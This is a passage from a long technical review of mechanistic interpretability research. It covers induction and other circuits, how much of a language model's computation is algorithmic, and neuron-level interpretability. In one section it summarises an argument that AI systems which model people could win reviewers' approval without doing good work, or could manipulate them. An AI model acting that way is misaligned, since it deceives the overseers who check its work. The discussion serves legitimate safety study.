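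The difference doesn't have to mean a different algorithm either. The experiment counts how many heads carry the answer at the last token, but doesn't show what each head does or how earlier tokens supply the information. One model might use three weak inhibition heads where another uses one strong one, and both would follow the same strategy. All five new pairs combine a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, which may reflect a common arrangement. "Different mechanism" in the paper's title is therefore a stronger claim than this experiment supports.

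He and colleagues also worked out what a limited number of interventions can establish. Their certificates are stopping rules with at most a 5% chance of certifying a false claim, however long the experiment runs. The number of interventions needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the best set of heads and the threshold. Certifying that two heads are enough took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair is 7.5 percentage points above the 90% threshold. Certifying that three are enough took 93,916 for GPT-2 small, whose best set is only 0.5 points above it.

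Testing every candidate set on a batch of prompts and taking the best score is much less reliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

He and colleagues also applied the certificates to seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was enough. In the other three, the success rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the 98% threshold, too close to settle with 200,000 interventions each. Showing that *no* smaller set is enough is harder because it requires ruling out every alternative. They established the exact circuit size at the 90% threshold in six of 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capital cities, the circuit had two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three heads in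 the models with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three were nearly perfect at the task.

### The case for shared circuits

Circuits can look different and still do the same thing, which is the best reply to these doubts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying random tokens from five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that were common or rare in the training data. Circuits within a model often differed considerably. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different groups overlapped by only 37%. But two circuits extracted from fresh samples of the *same* group overlapped by only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search for circuits rather than the tokens.

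The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. Connections that appeared for only one group helped on the other groups 81–97% as much as on their own group. In the four larger models, the connections that most groups had in common recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The previous-token and induction heads were the most consistent part, and every group shared 85–100% of that mechanism. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly detected that these models used different circuits for the two rules.

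This weakens the argument from non-uniqueness, because a list of connections can vary while the mechanism stays the same. But the study compared circuits within each model, so it can't show that two models share a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits produced by different reasonable analytic choices were not interchangeable, so researchers have to test interchangeability in each case.

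### Which circuits meet the stricter standards?

The table gives the strongest evidence for each circuit in one model, and then how far that evidence extends to others.

| Circuit | Best-studied model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Algorithm in the weights, in two-layer models | Same causal role in several large families; the matching step may differ |
| Successor heads | Weights and causal tests, in Pythia-1.4B | Same input–output rule in the weights of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models |
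| Copy suppression | Weights and causal tests, in GPT-2 small | Some evidence from weights in GPT-2 medium; mostly similar effects elsewhere |
| Completing ABA patterns | Causal role, in Llama-3.1 70B | Similar evidence in the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families; only the first stage in a toy model |
| Choosing a name | Causal role, in GPT-2 small | Most of the circuit in GPT-2 medium; parts of the strategy in other families |
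| Adding with waves | Algorithm in the weights, in toy models | Waves have a causal role in large models; the adding step is unknown |
| Breaking lines | Causal role, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Same behaviour and some related features |

Induction has the best overall evidence, because researchers have read the mechanism from the weights of small models and tested its causal role in many large ones. Successor heads are the strongest case for similar weights across large model families, although the test covers only what a head writes, not what determines where it attends. For the other circuits, the evidence across models is mostly limited to causal role or something weaker. The next step for induction would be to test large models with the patching method that separates K-composition from Q-composition.

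## What share of a language model's computation is algorithmic?

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a language model's computation is algorithmic, and the answer depends on what they count. Suppose a model has 144 attention heads, one of which attends only to the previous token. That head is algorithmic because its rule depends on position alone. It may contribute to almost every prediction, because later parts of the model use its output, but never determine one by itself. Its share would then be 0.7% if we count heads, nearly 100% if we count the predictions it contributes to, and zero if we count the predictions it can explain alone.

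The available studies count predictions, components or the behaviours that researchers can explain. None was designed to measure the algorithmic share as defined here, so every figure needs some interpretation.

### Predictions that need an earlier copy

Literal induction can supply the next token only if the current token has appeared before and the right token followed it. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) counted such cases to find out why gated convolution models predict text less well than transformers. These models replace attention with filters that combine tokens at distances fixed by the weights. Unlike an attention head, which can find a match at any distance, a fixed filter has to allow for every distance in advance.

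The researchers called a token an "AR hit", for associative recall, if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text. They excluded pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, such as "of the", because a model could have memorised those. AR hits made up 6.4% of the tokens in the Pile, a large collection of text. If *N* is a number of tokens and Δ*L* the difference in average loss between two models, the share of the difference that comes from AR hits is

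$$\frac{N_{\mathrm{AR}}\,\Delta L_{\mathrm{AR}}}{N\,\Delta L}$$

H3, a gated convolution model with about 360 million parameters, had a loss 0.88 nats higher than a transformer's on AR hits and 0.09 nats higher overall. AR hits therefore account for 0.064 × 0.88 / 0.09, or about 63%, of the overall gap. The published figure is 65.8%, presumably from unrounded losses. The average for the gated convolutions was 82%. Arora and colleagues then added an attention-like operation that acted only on repeated pairs, in fewer than 10% of a convolutional model's layers. The modified model outperformed the transformer, which is good evidence that the missing ability was recall.

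But the 82% is a share of the difference in performance between two kinds of model, not of everything a model does. It leaves out whatever both kinds do equally well, such as grammar or common phrases.

A newer comparison shows how much the figure depends on which model the transformer is compared with. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a transformer and four linear-attention models, which compress all earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Each had about 340 million parameters. The test data were educational web pages, and AR hits made up only 1.7% of the tokens, partly because the text and tokenizer differed from those in the earlier comparison. The table gives each model's extra loss over the transformer in nats, and the last column applies the formula above to these figures.

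| Model | AR hits | Other tokens | Share of the gap from AR hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | +0.18 | +0.04 | 7% |
| Gated Linear Attention | +0.22 | +0.02 | 16% |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.14 | +0.01 | 20% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | +0.12 | −0.02 | No gap; better overall |

The shares are rough because the published losses have only two decimal places. Gated DeltaNet's could be anywhere from 14% to 33%. All are still far below 82%, because AR hits are rarer in this data and the newer models trail the transformer by much less on each one. In *Zoology*, gated convolutions of a similar size had losses 0.65 to 0.88 nats higher than the transformer's on AR hits. So the share can fall from 82% to 7% because competing models improved, even if transformers work the same way as before.

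Lindqvist and Orvieto's data are more useful for separating the effect of an exact match from that of repetition alone. The transformer's loss was 5.79 nats the first time a rare token appeared in a text. On a second appearance, it was 4.03 if a different token came just before and 1.79 if the same token did. The drop from 5.79 to 4.03 doesn't need literal induction, since the preceding token has changed. The further drop to 1.79 is roughly what an exact match adds, though tokens that recur alongside the same tokens, such as surnames, may also be easier to predict for other reasons.

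Exact matches also had a large effect on question answering. Lindqvist and Orvieto edited documents to contain a different answer to a trivia question. The transformer gave the edited answer 16.4% of the time when the prompt posed the question normally, and 73.8% of the time when the prompt ended with the four words just before the answer in the document.

We could also estimate the share without rival models by counting the tokens that literal induction could predict, but the result depends just as much on the definition. The two AR-hit counts are 1.7% and 6.4%, while Şahin and colleagues, who also included common pairs, removed 31.7% of tokens from their training loss. All three figures may include tokens that a model predicts by some other route, such as "Dursley" after a second "Mrs", and all three leave out fuzzy induction.

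### Predictions that match a simple rule

A much larger share of predictions agrees with rules based on the training data. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with rules that look up what usually followed a short pattern of tokens. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule either keeps it, drops it or lets any token stand in its place. This gives 378 distinct rules. The probability that a rule assigns to token *t* is

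$$R(t) = \frac{\text{times the pattern came before } t}{\text{times the pattern came before any token}}$$

For example, one transformer predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to". A rule based on counts of what had followed the sequence of a full stop, any one token, and "loved to" made the same prediction.

Nguyen trained one model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a larger model on Wikipedia. For each prediction, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same top token. He also tried a single fixed rule that always uses the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data.

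| Agreement on the top token | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Model and the best of 378 rules | 79% | 68% |
| Model and the fixed rule | 57% | 44% |
| Model and the actual text | 70% | 55% |

The 68–79% in the first row is the share of predictions on which the model agrees with a rule chosen by a search that already has the model's answer, so it doesn't show how often the model follows n-gram rules. A large enough set of rules will contain a match for almost anything. If 378 independent rules each agreed with a model on just 1% of predictions, at least one of them would agree on 98%. The problem is less severe here because Nguyen's rules overlap heavily and he selected them by their full probabilities. The average distance between the model's probabilities and the best rule's also fell as he allowed longer patterns, which wouldn't happen if the matches were luck. But Nguyen calls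 the result a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation, because he has no way to predict which rule will fit.

The fixed rule avoids this problem, but its figures of 57% and 44% still measure only agreement in output, and different mechanisms can produce the same output. For example, almost any competent method will predict "time" after "once upon a".

Even if the model did follow the fixed rule, the result wouldn't count as algorithmic. The rule "use the longest pattern you have seen before" passes the renaming test, but the counts it uses are facts about English, much like the Knesset entry in a one-layer model. A high percentage of n-gram matches would then mean that most predictions are lookups, which is nearly the opposite of what the percentage might suggest.

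### Counting attention heads

Counting components at least measures something inside the model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu looked for induction heads in five models by measuring attention on sequences of random tokens. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the token that induction would select at least 50 times the attention that token would get under uniform attention.

| Model | Induction heads | All heads | Share |
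|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, 124 million parameters | 3–6 | 144 | 2.1–4.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 256 | 1.6% |

Removing these few heads nearly eliminated the ability to continue a random pair in all the models. But the number of heads counted depends on the cutoff. In Pythia 1B, lowering it from 50 times chance to 10 times chance raises the count from 3 heads to 11, or 8.6% of all heads. Counting every head that attends to the induction target more than chance would predict gives a share of 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. Yet in OLMo 1B, two heads, or 0.8% of the total, are enough to produce almost the whole effect.

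An induction head also needs a previous-token head. Xu found eight or nine strong previous-token heads in each of the three larger models, and removing them disabled induction too. In Pythia 1B, the two groups don't overlap, so the three induction heads and eight previous-token heads together make up 8.6% of the model's attention heads. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the two groups make up at most 4.7%.

Other heads suppress induction. Pythia 1B initially continued the random pairs correctly only 4.05% of the time. When Xu removed random heads from the same layers as the model's 11 broader induction heads, accuracy rose to an average of 8% over eight trials, and to 36% in another. A list of the heads that a behaviour needs will omit any that normally suppress it.

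These are all percentages of attention heads, which contain only about a third of the parameters in a standard transformer layer. Three of 128 heads would therefore contain about 0.8% of the layers' parameters.

Xu also reports that 17–19% of heads do "identifiable specialized" work in three models of different sizes, and treats the steady fraction as a structural fact about the models. That seems doubtful, because Xu counted recognisable attention patterns only among the top 30 of 144 heads, or the top 80 of 384. Both cutoffs are 20.8% of the total, so the result could not have been higher, and we would expect similar results at each size if most of the top-ranked heads qualify. Half of the recognised heads in the smallest model simply attended to their own position.

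### What all 144 heads of GPT-2 small seem to do

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, went through every head in GPT-2 small instead of searching for a particular kind. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer to split it into features. A feature's direction *d_i* has one section for each head, so the length of a section gives a rough idea of how much that head contributes:

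$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

In 14 of the 144 heads (9.7%), the ten features with the highest scores for that head were all related. Another 8 heads had only one or two exceptions, and 4 had two clear groups. The remaining 118 heads (81.9%) had features of several unrelated kinds. Head 10.2, for example, copies digits in numbered captions and also helps complete web addresses. On both tasks, removing it did more damage than removing any other head in its layer.

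If about 90% of heads do more than one job, we can't simply sort heads into "algorithmic" and "concept-dependent". Even the 14 that seem to do only one job may have others, since the researchers note that ten features are too few to rule out further roles. Some heads classed as polysemantic may also have only one job. The researchers put head 5.10 in that group because it responds to several unrelated topics, but keeping track of the topic could be a single job.

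They also list 43 notable heads with their apparent roles. Nine of these, or 6% of all the heads in the model, are previous-token, duplicate-token or induction heads, though some are weak or non-standard. Most of the others respond to particular words or kinds of meaning, such as government bodies, time and distance, or events that might have happened. The list is incomplete, since it omits head 10.7, whose effect is 76.9% copy suppression by one measure.

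Counting features instead of heads gives yet another answer. In a small two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features that came mostly from one induction head, about 5% of all the features in use. One is active when induction predicts "board" and others when it predicts other tokens, so the dictionary splits what a person would describe as one rule into many features. In an automated test, 450 of the 586 behaved as expected, compared with 3 of 500 features from elsewhere.

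Closer study can also change how a mechanism is classified. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name passes on where the repeated name first appeared, which sounds purely positional. Kissane and colleagues found that the signal mostly records whether that name came before or after the word "and". They replaced the attention outputs that carry the signal with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, on a scale where zeroing the outputs gives 0%. When the replacement prompts changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained about 44%. The signal therefore at least partly fails the renaming test, and other mechanisms that now look algorithmic might too.

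### Splitting the weights instead

Heads may be the wrong unit to count in the first place, since several can share one job. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from Goodfire, divided up the weights of a four-layer language model without regard to heads. The model has 67 million parameters, and they decomposed everything except the embedding and unembedding matrices. Their method extends the one that Christensen and Smith used on a toy induction model. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, or subcomponents, and a small remainder, Δ. As before, each piece has an importance rating, *g_c*, and training multiplies the piece by a number *m_c* between that rating and 1 while penalising any change in the model's output:

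$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top} + m_\Delta\,\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Here *v_c* is the direction a piece reads and *u_c* is the direction it writes. The older version chose the numbers *m_c* at random. Braun and colleagues added a search for the values that do the most damage, which makes it harder to overlook pieces that cancel out. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing only one changes the logit by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so both would look unimportant in a cruder test.

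The decomposition could use up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were ever active. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 at each position, or 2.1%. Braun and colleagues didn't sort the pieces by whether they follow an algorithmic rule, so we can't tell from this figure which of the 205 do.

The previous-token mechanism's share of the model depends heavily on the unit we count. Layer 1 has six heads, and one of them gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so the usual method would count one previous-token head. But a single pair of pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, produces attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing this pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated that attention in every head that had a moderate or strong amount of it. Five of the six heads seem to be at least weakly involved. The mechanism therefore takes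 up one head in six, five heads in six, or 2 of the 63 active query and key pieces in this layer. If we count by use, both pieces are important at more than 96% of tokens.

The same query piece also pairs with a key piece that responds mainly to punctuation, line breaks and brackets, which makes the heads attend back to the last boundary in the text. Another pair links forms of "to be" with an earlier "it", as in "it is", and describing this pair requires grammar. All three behaviours run through overlapping heads in one layer.

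### How complete is the decomposition?

The 205 pieces don't reproduce the model exactly. Braun and colleagues compared versions of the decomposed model with the original at earlier points in its training. A version that predicts text as well as the original did 10% of the way through training recovers 10% of the training compute.

| Version | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
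| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every piece with a rating above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with a rating above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A difference of 0.3 nats is more significant than it looks, because most of the improvement in a model's loss comes early in training and the last few tenths of a nat take most of the training. The decomposition also fails when the search for harmful values of *m_c* runs longer than it did in training. The real number of pieces that matter at each position is probably above 205.

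An explanation of a single prediction can be badly misleading if it includes too few of the model's pieces. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched for the pieces responsible and found six that raised the probability to 0.895 when all the others were removed. Four of the six carry the information that "princess" is female from that word to "lost". The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. But when the search could switch the other pieces partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set that withstood most of this interference contained 150 pieces. Many of them presumably suppress other continuations, and the researchers didn't try to interpret them all.

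The six-piece account also mixes algorithmic and concept-dependent computation, so it would be wrong to count the prediction as wholly one or the other. The heads look back from "lost" to "princess" as part of the general previous-token behaviour, which depends only on position, but they carry information about gender.

A simpler rule doesn't necessarily need fewer pieces, either. Closing the bracket in "< u , v" seems much closer to an algorithm than choosing a pronoun, but it took 158 pieces by the stricter test, slightly more than the princess sentence took, and 14 by the lenient test.

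### Behaviours that researchers can explain

The remaining approach is to try to explain a model's behaviour on many prompts and count how often this works. Attribution graphs show how features influence one another on a single prompt. In the study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues reported that these graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

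The one-quarter figure is the method's success rate, as judged by the people who used it, on prompts they had chosen. Lindsey and colleagues added that even their successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The gap between 6 and 150 pieces in the princess example illustrates how much an appealing explanation may leave out.

The successes included addition, but also behaviour that isn't algorithmic, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas and planning a rhyme. Some algorithmic behaviour would be among the failures, because the graphs treat attention patterns as given. They can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended there. An induction head matches the current token with an earlier one when it computes its attention pattern, and the graphs leave that computation out. Kamath and colleagues later extended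 the method to attention in their work on "Aunt Sally", but the estimate of a quarter came before that.

### Why the percentages can't be added

These percentages overlap, so adding them could count the same prediction five times. Suppose a model predicts "Dursley" after the second "Mrs" in a novel. The token may be an AR hit, and one of the 378 n-gram rules might predict the same token. The heads that copy the name are among the roughly 2% of heads classed as induction heads, and their weights are among the pieces active at that position. An attribution graph might also explain part of the prediction.

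These figures also have different denominators and can't be converted into one another. In *Zoology*, 6.4% of tokens accounted for 66% to 100% of the gap between the transformer and individual gated convolutions. One pair of pieces in the Goodfire model makes up a tiny fraction of its weights but matters at nearly every token. The studies also cover different models, most of them very small by current standards.

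If only heads with a recognised position or matching rule count as algorithmic, the algorithmic share is roughly 4–9% of attention heads in the three larger models that Xu studied and in GPT-2 small, and a smaller percentage of all parameters. That is close to a minimum, because it leaves out most copying, ordering and counting mechanisms and anything algorithmic in the MLPs. There is no comparable maximum, because nobody has classified the remaining parts, most heads have several functions, and Lindsey and colleagues found no satisfying explanation for about three-quarters of the prompts they tried.

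Algorithmic parts are probably a minority of a language model's components. When Kissane and colleagues inspected a whole model, most of the roles they could name involved particular words, grammar or topics. Even so, algorithmic parts probably contribute to most of a model's predictions, usually by moving or selecting information whose content depends on meaning.

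## How much can be understood without knowing human concepts?

Someone who saw a language model's tokens only as numbers could still find its literal induction heads, because the usual test for them uses random tokens. How much else they could learn has some practical importance, because a few AI safety researchers have suggested building AI systems that know as little as possible about people.

### Systems without models of people

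Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give several reasons for this, one of which concerns checking an AI system's work. Suppose a very capable system designs a city's transit network, and people review and approve it. If the system knows little about what people approve of, a design that looks good probably is good. If it knows a lot, the design may be better at winning approval than at moving passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

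They also argue that a system with an accurate model of people is close to one that manipulates them, and that programming errors are more dangerous in such a system. For example, if an error reversed the sign of the system's goal, a goal about puzzles would be safer than one about human preferences.

A system of this kind might make a trustworthy inspector of language models, since it would be worse at misleading the people who read its reports. It would have to work from a model's weights and activations and treat the tokens as arbitrary numbers. Kumar and Garrabrant do not discuss interpretability, but they point out that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about the person who set it. This problem is especially serious here because a language model's weights reveal far more about the people whose text it learned from, so the inspector could end up with a model of people just from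 studying the weights.

### What the renaming test leaves out

The renaming test gives a first idea of what such an inspector could describe. The table shows the test's results for circuits from earlier sections and what a description of each rule would still need.

| Circuit | Renaming test | What the description still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Literal induction | Passes | Nothing |
| Completing ABA patterns | Passes | Nothing |
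| Copy suppression | Rule passes | Exceptions that the trained head makes, such as "of" and "the" |
| Choosing a name | Passes once the set of names is given | Which tokens are names |
| Addition | Fails as it stands | The number each token stands for |
| Breaking lines | Fails as it stands | The length of each token and a prediction of the next word |
| Succession | Fails | The ordered lists |
| Rhyme matching | Matching fails, copying passes | Which words sound alike |
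| "The Colosseum is in" → "Rome" | Fails | The fact itself |

A list of token numbers, *S*, can replace the concept of a name in the name circuit's three-step rule. Someone could then state and use the rule without knowing that *S* has anything to do with people.

It is hard to know where to stop, though. We could handle rhymes in the same way, by sorting words into numbered sets that sound alike, and landmarks by listing pairs of tokens. If we allow lists of any kind, every rule passes. What differs is how much work each entry does. Suppose that 1,000 of a model's 50,000 tokens are names. The information needed to pick them out is at most

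$$\log_2 \binom{50{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 7{,}100 \text{ bits}$$

which is less than a kilobyte. With that list, one rule covers about a million ordered pairs of names. A list of landmarks gains only one landmark from each new entry, and the rule that goes with it ("output whatever the list gives") does almost nothing. Succession and rhyme fall somewhere between these two cases.

The inspector would also have to find the lists. Gould and colleagues tested for successor heads by comparing tokens only within lists they already knew. An inspector without those lists would have to compare all 50,000 tokens, and the highest-scoring one might not be the successor. Wang and colleagues likewise began with sentences about John and Mary because they already knew what an indirect object was. Passing the renaming test therefore shows that someone could state a rule without human concepts, but not that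 they could have discovered it without them.

### From a network to a program

For small networks, a computer can make the discovery too. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a method called MIPS that turns a trained network into a short Python program automatically. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state. If *x_i* is the current item, *h_i* the hidden state and *y_i* the output, then

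$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

MIPS first searches for a very small network that does the task perfectly, and rewrites its weights in a simpler but equivalent form. The hidden states of such networks often fall into tight clusters, which MIPS tries to replace with whole numbers or bits. For example, if the only values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, which differ by multiples of 1.5, MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. The functions *f* and *g* then become tables of whole numbers, and MIPS looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce them.

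One network learned to add binary numbers, and its hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. There are 24 ways to assign the four two-bit codes to four clusters, and MIPS kept the one that gave the shortest program. If *c* and *d* are the current digits of the two numbers, the program updates its bits *a* and *b* as follows:

$$a' = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b' = 1 \text{ if } b+c+d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

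The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The bit *a* is the digit of the answer, and *b* is the carry from school arithmetic. MIPS found the carry without being given the concept. Michaud and colleagues then used a program-checking tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. No one has established as much about addition in a large language model.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, with three attempts per task to work out a program from example inputs and outputs. Three of the tasks MIPS solved came from Newtonian mechanics, including motion under gravity and on a spring. MIPS names variables only by letters, so nothing in these programs identifies a number as a position or a speed, yet they gave the right answer in every test.

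This is a success for structure alone, but a limited one. MIPS failed on addition in bases 3 to 7 and on balanced brackets. It also failed when a network stored a continuous quantity, as in the tasks of finding the most frequent number. Language models seem to store such quantities often. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represents character counts on a curve. Michaud and colleagues left transformers to future work. Their inputs were also only bits and integers, so there was little about the world for a program to leave out. The result shows that an automatic method can sometimes recover an algorithm when the task is purely algorithmic, but not how much of a language model's work is purely algorithmic.

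### Plausible labels on random networks

Another argument for relying on structure is that human labels can look convincing even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most. The researchers then tested how well the description predicted which tokens would activate the feature.

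In the larger models, trained networks and networks with random weights had similar scores, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance. This suggests that random networks score higher than the control because they still treat each occurrence of a token in much the same way. A feature can therefore respond to the single token "dog", and the label "the word *dog*" will be accurate, but that isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about dogs.

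Heap and colleagues got a clearer difference from a measure that needs no labels. Let *p_t* be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, among the texts that activate it most. The entropy of the feature is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer as features became less tied to particular tokens. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. An inspector could calculate entropy from token numbers alone, but would also need other measures because the control had high entropy too.

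Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept parts of the autoencoder random rather than changing the language model. Descriptions of the features from their best version scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.5 for guessing. The features in this version were only partly random, because training could still turn each one's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a stricter version, which fixed at random what each feature responded to, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

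Labels can also fail because a direction's effect may change with the strength at which it is added. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. A label naming any one of those tasks would be wrong at the other three strengths.

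These results are good reasons to distrust labels as evidence, but they don't show that structural measures are reliable. Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four kinds they tried captured about 71% of the variance, a purely structural score, but found only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. Heap and colleagues found that features from trained models were more abstract than those from random models, a difference that standard scores missed, and they do not claim that the trained models' features are meaningless.

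### What individual neurons respond to

The case that human concepts are unavoidable comes mainly from recent work on MLP neurons. For several years, most researchers thought neurons were too polysemantic to study directly. They usually explained this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. This is why they began training sparse autoencoders.

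Opinion has started to shift toward using neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's circuits are as sparse when described with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. Linsefors (2026) gives theoretical reasons in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* to expect something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where interference between features would create too much noise. If neurons are usable as they are, researchers can avoid the problems of a separately trained dictionary.

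In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using older tools on an older model. The new figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job.

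One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Only someone who knows how these things are related can recognize each set of responses as a single function. During training, a third neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Spelling explains the early stages, but connecting them to the last one requires knowing what "diy" stands for.

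In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like OLMoE, has MLP experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes", according to which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

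AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether a model could predict the neuron's behaviour from the description. The model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to a neuron's subject, such as Colorado, so a vague description might do almost as well. In a harder test, the model simulated the neuron's activations, and these replaced its real ones where it was strongly active. The simulated activations undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most the test could restore. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what these neurons do when they are strongly active.

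In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons write. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still serve unrelated functions on different occasions, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the 90% estimate. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

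The descriptions that make neurons readable throughout this work are mostly about people, places and things, as are most of the roles that Kissane and colleagues found for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. This supports the view that structure alone would leave most of a model's content unexplained. But examples aren't enough to estimate what percentage would be unexplained, and researchers may prefer to show neurons with memorable subjects.

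### More neurons in larger models

Even individually readable neurons would be hard to use if every prediction needed very many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted by a group called inneratom-ai (2026), examined 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token to prevent the loss from rising more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire study.

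| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The group also found that the model Tigges and colleagues studied looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, which processes every token. Under the same rule, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

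This doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, because a model could use 286,000 neurons that each have one clear function. The group plans a separate study of the labels. The number of neurons does matter for understanding a whole prediction, since nobody can read 286,000 descriptions, however accurate. A person could group the neurons by topic, but an inspector without human concepts would have to group them by their connections, much as Tigges and colleagues did when they sorted activations into modes.

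### Finding a mechanism and saying what it is about

The two cases conflict less once we separate finding a mechanism from saying what it is about. Shone and Dunlap describe one neuron, number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that makes the model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. We can describe its effect without human concepts, as raising the score of one particular token. An automated description of what activates it, written in ordinary language, did not mention John at all, so the structural description is more useful here.

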